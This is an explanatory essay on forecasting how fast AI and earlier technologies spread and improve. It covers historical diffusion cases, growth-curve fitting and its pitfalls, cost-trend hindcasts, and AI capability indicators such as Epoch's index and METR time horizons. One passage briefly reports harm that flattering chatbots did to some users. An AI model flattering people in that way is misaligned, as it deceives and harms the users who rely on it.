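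*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains why hybrid corn spread later in some regions than in others. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that level until after 1948. The delay was partly due to the supply of seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit, and good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s.

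Once hybrid seed was available, it spread faster in some states than in others. The hybrid share of corn acreage rose from 12% to 88% in about four years in Iowa and about eight in Alabama. A 15 to 20% improvement in yield adds more bushels per acre where yields are already high, and more money per farm where farms grow a lot of corn. Those two measures of profit explained much of the difference in speed and a good part of the difference in the share hybrids eventually reached. That share was nearly 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

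Even in Iowa, almost no farmer planted only hybrids in the first year. Most tried them on a small part of their land and expanded later, so the share of farmers who had adopted hybrids was much higher than the share of land planted with them.

Sutch argues in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led later adopters to switch, and that better varieties then kept adoption going. Profit could still explain the differences between regions, but if he is right, the date of the takeoff depended partly on the weather. Someone forecasting in 1933 could have worked out where hybrids would be most profitable and still have been far off about the year adoption would take off.

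### Forty years of electric motors

Farmers could plant hybrid seed in their existing fields and change little else. Electric motors are the standard example of a technology whose full benefits came only after its users had rebuilt their workplaces.

A factory of the 1870s usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

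Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, so in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. This was sensible because the shafts were already there and workers knew how to maintain them. Steam was also still cheaper for large plants. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and only 3% of American homes had electric light.

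From the mid-1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The final step was to give every machine its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order the work moved, instead of lining them up under a shaft. Factories could occupy a single floor, with lighter walls and roofs, and one department could stop for changes while the others kept running.

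Few owners took that final step before the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the money owners would have lost by tearing down old factories that still worked. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, as firms built new plants designed for it.

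The gains came in the same decade. For about thirty years, manufacturing output had outpaced the labor and capital that went into it by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it outpaced them by more than 5% a year. Output per hour, in the series Devine uses, rose 12% in the decade before 1919 and 72% in the decade after. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a general cause.

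Changes in the labor market were another general cause, alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to hire carefully and waste less labor. David and Wright think the surge came from electricity and the labor changes together, helped by favorable conditions for investment. The forty-year delay depended on the price of power, the age of factories and a world war, so it would be a mistake to expect the same delay for every major technology.

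### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganizing work is expensive, and national accounts mostly don't record it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later.

Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around a new technology. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the company has also produced a valuable redesign. The next year all 100 go back to production, and the better process lets them make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 28% higher than the year before, but 15% higher than at the start. A graph of the measured figures dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

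Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computers. When they counted the hidden investment that accompanied hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 came out 15.9% above the official level. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the effect was larger for software than for hardware, and still small but growing for AI.

The J-curve is a claim about measurement, but much of the delay with electric motors was real, because factories that still ran on shafts couldn't get most of the benefits. The J-curve also isn't evidence that gains are coming, since a technology that never becomes useful would produce the same disappointing early statistics. A forecaster who invokes it needs separate evidence that firms are spending heavily on reorganization and that the reorganization is starting to work.

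### Whether diffusion has sped up

Countries have clearly become faster to start using new technologies. In their draft, Comin and Hobijn found that the delay between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so it started long before the internet. It can't continue at this rate indefinitely, because the delay can't fall below zero.

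Fink and colleagues fitted a percentage decline, which avoids that problem. They found that the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two-thirds over a century. Extending that trend to a technology invented in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years. AI chatbots arrived much sooner, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022.

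These datasets overstate how fast the newest technologies spread. A technology from 2001 can't show a forty-year lag in data that end in 2023, and technologies of the same generation that have been slow to spread aren't in the sample yet. Fink and colleagues find a much steeper decline in lags for inventions after 1990, but they have only three of them, all successive generations of mobile network. The bias matters much less for inventions from before 1950, which have had time to show long lags, so it doesn't account for the longer-term decline.

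There is less evidence that intensity of use has sped up. Developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, and among inventions from before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. The gap appears to close for mobile networks, but those figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that a technology's spread did not follow an S-curve when they measured how much people used it. Use can keep growing long after nearly everyone has adopted a technology.

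Much of the recent speed comes from products that run on equipment people already own. Electricity needed power stations and wiring, and cars needed better roads and places to buy fuel. The early internet reached homes over existing telephone lines, and a chatbot needs only a phone or a browser. Heavy use of AI requires data centers and power for them, but new users don't have to wait for this infrastructure to be built near them.

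*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many people spoke a language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational AI model. Between 2020 and 2024 the number grew without the slow first phase that the paper found for mobile phones, personal computers and electric vehicles. Developers can add hundreds of languages by releasing one model, so this growth shows how quickly AI can become available, but not how many of those speakers used it or how well it worked in their language.

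### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this history to forecast the pace of AI-driven change. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades, because there is a limit to how fast people and organizations can adopt it.

They divide progress into invention, which produces new methods and capabilities; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and organizations adapt to them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that every stage has its own speed limit. Companies have to change how they work, as factories did for electricity, and sometimes laws and norms have to change too. He argues that slow adoption also holds back innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the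 internet and must now learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

Narayanan also distinguishes how many people use a technology from how much they use it. In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, labor productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are now dated, but they show the same gap between trying a tool and doing much of one's work with it that Griliches saw on Iowa farms.

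Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, considers what would follow if developers can't build human-level AI in isolation from the world. The argument about learning by doing depends on that condition. If companies can improve AI mainly inside their own laboratories, its capabilities can advance before hospitals and banks adopt it. The AI-driven speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic is evidence that at least one important feedback loop runs inside a laboratory. It doesn't refute the claim about the wider economy, where a much better model would still be subject to the same procurement rules and professional licensing requirements.

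Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), stressing that "normal" technologies can have effects nobody foresees. AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted hadn't materialized. This limits the electricity analogy, because a person can come to depend on a chatbot without any company redesigning its work. Some harms and some benefits can therefore arrive decades before the productivity gains.

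Some critics accept much of the argument about diffusion but object to calling AI a "normal technology". *AI is not normal technology* agrees that diffusion is slow in areas where safety is critical, but maintains that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The two sides disagree about how large the effects will eventually be, but they could still give the same dates.

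AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help with its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can do some of the work of reorganizing a business around it, such as writing the software that connects it to company records, drafting new procedures and training staff. If that kind of work accounts for most of the delay, the delay should shrink as AI improves. AI does less to shorten delays caused by legislation, the life of existing equipment or managers' reluctance to hand over responsibility. New firms can avoid some of these obstacles by building around AI from the start, as the new plants of the 1920s did with motors, but they need time to take business from established firms.

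Critics can also point to the speed of AI's early uptake. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) cites a study of one American university in which AI adoption outpaced a classical benchmark by a factor of 2.34. This is good evidence against a slow start but weak evidence about the later stages, since trying a free website takes little effort. The paper's own mathematical model produces booms and busts when investment or diffusion is very fast. The model shows only that this is possible, but that is a reason not to assume that a fast start will continue smoothly.

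### Choosing a reference class for AI

The simplest way to use these cases is to measure how long a past technology took to reach half of American homes or adults, then count the same number of years from the release of ChatGPT.

| Reference class | Start of the count | Half of homes or adults | Delay | Same delay from late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | Edison's first sales of power, 1882 | About 1920 | About 38 years | About 2060 |
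| Internet | Mosaic web browser, 1993 | About 2000 | About 7 years | About 2030 |
| Smartphones | iPhone, 2007 | About 2012 | 5 to 6 years | About 2028 |

The choice of reference class moves the date by more than thirty years. Starting the internet count in 1983, as in Fink and colleagues' data, makes the delay 17 years and moves the date from 2030 to about 2040. In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, so first use spread faster than even the smartphone row implied. The electricity row can still be a reasonable guide to how long it takes firms to rebuild their work around AI. A forecast that covers both first use and reorganization should therefore use a different reference class for each.

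In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimated the share of firms that would use AI regularly in core business functions by 2034 if adoption followed the path of electricity, of computers and the internet, or of mobile phones. For the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, the estimates ranged from 30% on the electricity path to about 60% on the mobile phone path.

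To estimate the effect on output, they multiplied the share of firms adopting AI by the share of tasks it can speed up and by an average gain of 30% on those tasks. In the United States and Britain, AI then adds 0.4 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the slow scenario and up to 1.3 in the fast one. After ten years, output per hour would be about 4% or about 14% higher than without AI. Labor productivity growth across the G7 averaged 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD figure quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). For a country growing at that rate, the slow scenario would raise growth by two-thirds and the fast one would triple it.

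Only part of that range comes from the reference class. Doubling adoption from 30% to 60% would roughly double the gain, from 0.4 to 0.8 points. The rest comes from including software that extends what language models can do, since the slow scenario assumes only the models of 2023. The fast scenario isn't an upper limit either, because both the 30% gain and the ratings of which tasks AI can speed up come from studies of early systems. A forecaster who expects much more capable AI would have to raise those numbers as well, and they can't be estimated from the history of adoption.

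## What a growth curve fitted to early data can show

Forecasters who doubt that AI resembles electricity or the smartphone can instead fit a curve to AI's own first few years of data and extend it. Early data are usually enough to estimate how fast something is growing, which is often all that a forecast one or two years ahead requires. A ten-year forecast can depend more on where the growth will stop than on anything else, and early data provide very little information about that.

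### Two ceilings with the same beginning

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here N is the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology by time t, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the start. The midpoint, t0, is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and begins to slow. The same curve can be written as a rule for growth at any moment:

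growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

The ceiling appears only in the last factor. When adoption is at 1%, that factor is 0.95 for a ceiling of 20% and 0.99 for a ceiling of 80%, so growth is almost the same in both cases.

The table follows three technologies that all start at 1%.

| Years from start | Ceiling 20%, r = 0.7 | Ceiling 80%, r = 0.7 | Ceiling 80%, r = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
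| 2 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 18% |
| 8 | 19% | 62% | 51% |

After two years, the first two technologies are 0.4 percentage points apart. A survey of 1,000 people is too small to distinguish them, because its standard error at that level is about 0.6 points. After three years the gap is 1.5 points, and a forecaster could begin to guess which ceiling was right, but only by knowing the growth rate exactly, which nobody does. The technology in the last column has a slightly lower growth rate and stays within 0.2 points of the first for all three years, yet by year eight it has reached 51%, compared with 19% for the first. From three years of data, a forecaster could estimate that r is somewhere around 0.6 or 0.7 but would learn almost nothing about K.

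These examples assume that the true curve is logistic, which makes the problem easier than it usually is. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers S-curves of other shapes. If growth stays exactly exponential until adoption reaches half the ceiling, even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. The paper also simulates epidemics in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. Two epidemics with very different levels of immunity produce the same number of cases for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Adoption of a new technology can behave the same way if the first users are enthusiasts and everyone else has different reasons for adopting it or not.

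Software will still fit a ceiling to early data, but that ceiling is often too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits made before the midpoint tend to place the midpoint close to the present. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so these fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever that level is. One forecast they cite, published in July 2020, predicted about 14 million total COVID-19 infections worldwide. A little over a year later, the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong resistance to growth early on. The review *Forecasting* (2020) similarly recommends trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. This corrects for the bias toward low ceilings, but the highest fit can still be far from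 the truth.

Once most of the growth has happened, a fit can be very precise. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic curve to all the oil that the United States had produced by traditional methods. The data covered 85% of the curve, and the estimated uncertainty in the ceiling was only 2.8% either way. The ceiling applies only to those methods, however. Overall American oil production peaked in 1970, much as the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1956, but fracking later lifted it above that peak. A curve fitted to the progress of one AI technique has the same limitation, because another technique may take over when the first levels off.

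Outside knowledge can narrow the range of plausible ceilings. Adoption can't exceed 100%, and a product that only hospitals can use can't spread beyond hospitals. Knowing the growth rate from another source may also help. In a simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, the true ceiling was 1, and the estimates from five noisy early readings averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because Sandberg and colleagues assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the middle of that range is the true ceiling.

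Without such knowledge, a forecaster has to spread probability over several ceilings. In the example above, a forecaster who thought ceilings of 20% and 80% equally likely would expect adoption of about 40% after eight years, on average. Neither curve is near 40% that year, so reporting both outcomes would be more useful than reporting the average.

### The Bass model

Companies that forecast sales of new products often use a curve published by Frank Bass, a marketing professor, in 1969. It separates people who adopt a product independently from people who adopt it because others have. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the basic equation as

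dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The first bracket is the share still to come. Among these people, p is the rate at which they adopt on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The term qF is the rate at which they adopt by imitation, and it rises as the number of users grows. Multiplying F by m, the total number of people who will ever adopt, gives the number of adopters so far.

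Typical values for consumer products are about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, 3.6% of eventual adopters have the product after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Imitation overtakes independent adoption once about 8% of them have the product, and sales peak after 6.2 years, calculated as ln(q/p)/(p + q).

If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with growth rate q, so m is as hard to estimate early on as K. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the model to 12 innovations repeatedly, adding later data each time. Whenever the number of adopters in the data rose by 10%, the estimate of m rose by about 5% and the estimate of q fell by about 10%. At that rate, the estimated market size, m, would grow by about 40% while adoption doubled, even though the model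 treats m as constant.

Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same drift in artificial data generated from the Bass model itself, so it can occur even when the model is correct. Under conditions like those in marketing, the estimate of m could be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high. Short, noisy series don't contain enough information to estimate three parameters reliably. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible increased the drift in the six innovations they tested. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found opposite patterns of drift depending on whether the adoption curve was skewed towards early or late buyers.

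A high estimate of q also doesn't prove that people were copying one another. Sales may accelerate because the price is falling or the product is improving, and that acceleration would raise the estimate of q, which represents imitation in the basic model. The cause matters for a forecast because imitation may continue after price cuts stop.

A forecaster with only a short series can borrow parameters from older products. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) pooled results from 213 applications of diffusion models and showed how to combine them with new data. The forecaster relies mostly on past products at first and on the new product's own sales later. This is a sensible use of base rates, but the forecaster again faces the problem of choosing a reference class.

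For short forecasts, a straight line may do as well as an S-curve. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) compared several S-curves on 25 technologies that were going out of use. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data points matched or beat every S-curve. Decline may differ from growth, but the result fits the arithmetic above, in which the choice of ceiling made little difference for the first few years.

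### An S-curve for AI agents

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used logistic curves to project how widely organizations in five American technology regions would deploy AI agents by 2030. They chose the parameters to agree with surveys, regional data and industry projections instead of fitting them to a series of adoption figures. Their growth rates run from 0.48 to 0.85 a year, within limits of 0.25 and about 2.1 taken from outside figures. Adoption would take almost 18 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at the lower limit, and about two years at the upper limit.

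The ceilings are 92% for the San Francisco Bay Area, 85% for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 78% for New York. They have a large effect on the conclusions because Gupta and Kumar multiply the level of deployment by ratings of what AI can do to get a risk score for each occupation. By 2030, credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists score between 0.43 and 0.47 in the Bay Area, above the 0.35 threshold for moderate risk. If the Bay Area ceiling were 60%, which early adoption figures can't rule out, the same occupations would score between 0.28 and 0.31, all below the threshold.

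Gupta and Kumar place the midpoints between early 2024 and late 2025, partly because a McKinsey survey found that 62% of firms were experimenting with agents by mid-2025. But the survey measured adoption, and the risk scores depend on intensity of use, which could reach its midpoint much later.

### Testing trend lines on old data

Costs don't have to level off as adoption does, so forecasters often extend them as exponential trends. Researchers can test this practice by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

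In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. The best known is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well, but it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

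The two laws performed similarly because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially. If cost falls as exp(−at) and cumulative production grows as exp(gt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. The data therefore can't show whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Similarly, a forecast of AI progress based on calendar year and one based on total investment may agree until investment slows.

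Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the errors of such forecasts should grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The noise unit is the standard deviation of the yearly shock. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error, in squared noise units, is roughly

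τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which adds to the forecast error every year. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five past changes, the variance is 10 + 20 = 30, so the typical error (its square root) is 5.5 noise units. With thirty past changes, the variance is 13.3 and the typical error is 3.7 units. More history reduces the error from the trend estimate but not the error from future shocks, which alone is 3.2 units.

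The full formula multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the noise. That raises the two typical errors to 7.7 and 3.8 units. When Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were around twice as large as predicted, which makes typical errors about 40% larger. Each year's shock tended to be in the same direction as the previous year's, so the shocks partly reinforced one another.

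The size of a noise unit varies widely between technologies. The next table applies the simpler formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's examples, assuming thirty past changes and a forecast ten years ahead. The last column divides the error by the yearly trend to show roughly how many years early or late the technology would reach a given cost.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
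|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2% | 8% | 4 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | Factor of 1.7 | 5 to 6 years |
| Transistors | 39% | Factor of 2.4 | 2 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | Factor of 21 | 4 years |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily, so forecasts of their future cost can be badly wrong, but forecasts of when they will reach a given cost aren't necessarily worse than for slower-improving technologies. A forecast for DNA sequencing could easily be off by a factor of 20 on the price in ten years, but by only four years on when it will reach a particular price. A forecaster of AI should therefore say whether the margin of error applies to the cost or the date.

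These hindcasts are strong evidence that cost trends often persist, but they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the full period of the data. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was among the 13 they removed. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would fail. Farmer and Lafond report that the results changed little when they varied the selection of data. Even among the technologies they kept, progress was slightly slower than predicted at the longest horizons, though the evidence for this is weak.

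They also found that forecasts of these technologies became more accurate on average as they used longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes. Forecasters who want to discard older data because they notice a recent acceleration therefore need some reason to think that the process has changed.

### Experts and trend lines

Experts ought to notice when a process has changed, whereas extending a trend assumes that it hasn't. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested this by comparing experts' forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), the technologies were nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar panels and two kinds of electrolyzer, a device that makes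 hydrogen from water.

The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were usually closer. Experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030. But both sets of forecasts were mostly too pessimistic, with median forecasts of 2019 costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think new policies and changes in the energy market probably made costs fall faster than in the past.

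The comparison covers only a few technologies from one industry, with forecasts reaching no more than ten years ahead. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. The same policies affected several of the technologies, so the five underestimates aren't independent evidence. Expert opinion can also change quickly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future wind power costs to be about 50% lower than experts had predicted five years earlier.

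Asking experts about a technology's characteristics, then estimating its pace from past data, may work better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. Researchers then use data on similar technologies to convert those ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs.

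### Internet traffic and the 100-day doubling

None of these margins of error accounts for incorrect data. In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted the figure, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days against what networks had published about their traffic. They concluded that traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 was doubling only about once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold in three years if it doubles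 yearly.

Companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they needed, partly because they believed traffic was growing explosively. Many of them, including WorldCom, went bankrupt after 2000. The internet did transform the economy, and traffic that doubles every year is growing very fast by most standards. But people mistook a brief burst for a lasting trend and kept repeating the growth rate without measuring it again. Fitting a better curve wouldn't have helped, but a forecaster could have asked who had measured the traffic and when.

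### When a technology speeds its own development

Correct data can also mislead if the process that produced them changes. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If a technology helps people improve it, its doubling time may shorten, making growth faster than exponential. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over long periods have found such faster growth, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

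A simple equation covers the possibilities:

dx/dt = a × x^b

Here x is the level of the technology. If b is 1, growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if b is above 1, and more time if b is below 1. A technology that speeds its own development raises b, but the remaining problems usually get harder as people solve the easy ones, which lowers b. Doubling times therefore shorten only if the first effect outweighs the second.

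If a is 0.7, b is 1 and x starts at 1, x reaches 2.0 after one year, 4.1 after two and about 270 after eight. If b is 1.1 instead, x reaches 2.1, 4.5 and about 3,700 at the same points. Early data are therefore as poor a guide to future acceleration as to a ceiling, and a forecaster who extends the exponential could predict far too little or far too much growth.

With b at 1.1, the equation also gives an infinite value after about 14 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must slow the growth before then. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to about two thousand years of estimates of world population. They reasoned that more people make more discoveries, which allow the world to support more people. The curve fitted well and became infinite on November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked within a decade of the forecast, as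 families began to have fewer children, and about 8.3 billion people were alive when the date arrived.

That failure doesn't show that feedback in AI will be weak, and the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic is a reason to take strong feedback seriously. But a one-time speedup would only replace one exponential with a steeper one. Accelerating growth requires the speedup itself to keep increasing, and several doublings may pass before anyone can detect that. With b at 1.1, the fourth doubling takes only 19% less time than the first, and ordinary yearly noise in transistor costs could hide a difference that small.

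## What the early indicators of AI progress and use measure

A curve fitted to past data shows an acceleration only after it has lasted a while, so forecasters also watch measurements that might show one sooner. These early indicators range from test scores, available within days of a new model's release, to employment statistics, available months or years after people start using the model. Test scores are the most precise, but inferring effects on jobs or output from them takes several uncertain steps.

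### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most measures of capability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and nobody can directly compare its scores with those on a harder successor. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

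expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates these values together from the whole table of results. This lets it compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

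In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year.

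Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration around that time in four measures and found it in three. The fourth used coding tests that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line best fitted its results over the whole period. Developers haven't concentrated on that setup in recent training, so some of the acceleration in the other measures may be specific to the skills they did train.

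Small differences on the index mean little. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. A bigger problem for forecasters is that an extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor but doesn't necessarily add a fixed amount of usefulness in a job.

Epoch's test on its own work shows how far index scores can diverge from performance at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, although they are level on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.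 Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The results come from one small organization with its own standards, and a pass mark can hide fast progress. A model at 82% of the standard might reach it within one or two more releases, or it might lack something that more training of the same kind won't provide.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted indicator of AI's pace, measures capability by how long tasks take humans. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of one hour means that a model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour. The model may take minutes or much longer to do them.

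METR first times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks. It then has each model attempt every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

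The gap between these horizons can be large. In May 2026, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours (discussed in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, 2026). Those two values imply that b is about 0.85, and extending the curve puts the 95% horizon at about half an hour. A company that can tolerate one failure in two would therefore judge the model able to take over much longer tasks than a company that can tolerate only one in twenty.

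*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a revised set of tasks. On the new tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old ones, while the doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. Extrapolated over two years, a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 48-fold, while one that doubles every 196 days grows 13-fold. Starting from 16 hours, the first would reach more than four months of full-time work and the second about five weeks.

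The newest estimates have also been the least certain. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers 16 months of progress. The model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so METR had few failures on hard tasks from which to estimate its limit.

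METR addressed this in November by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as both improving and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

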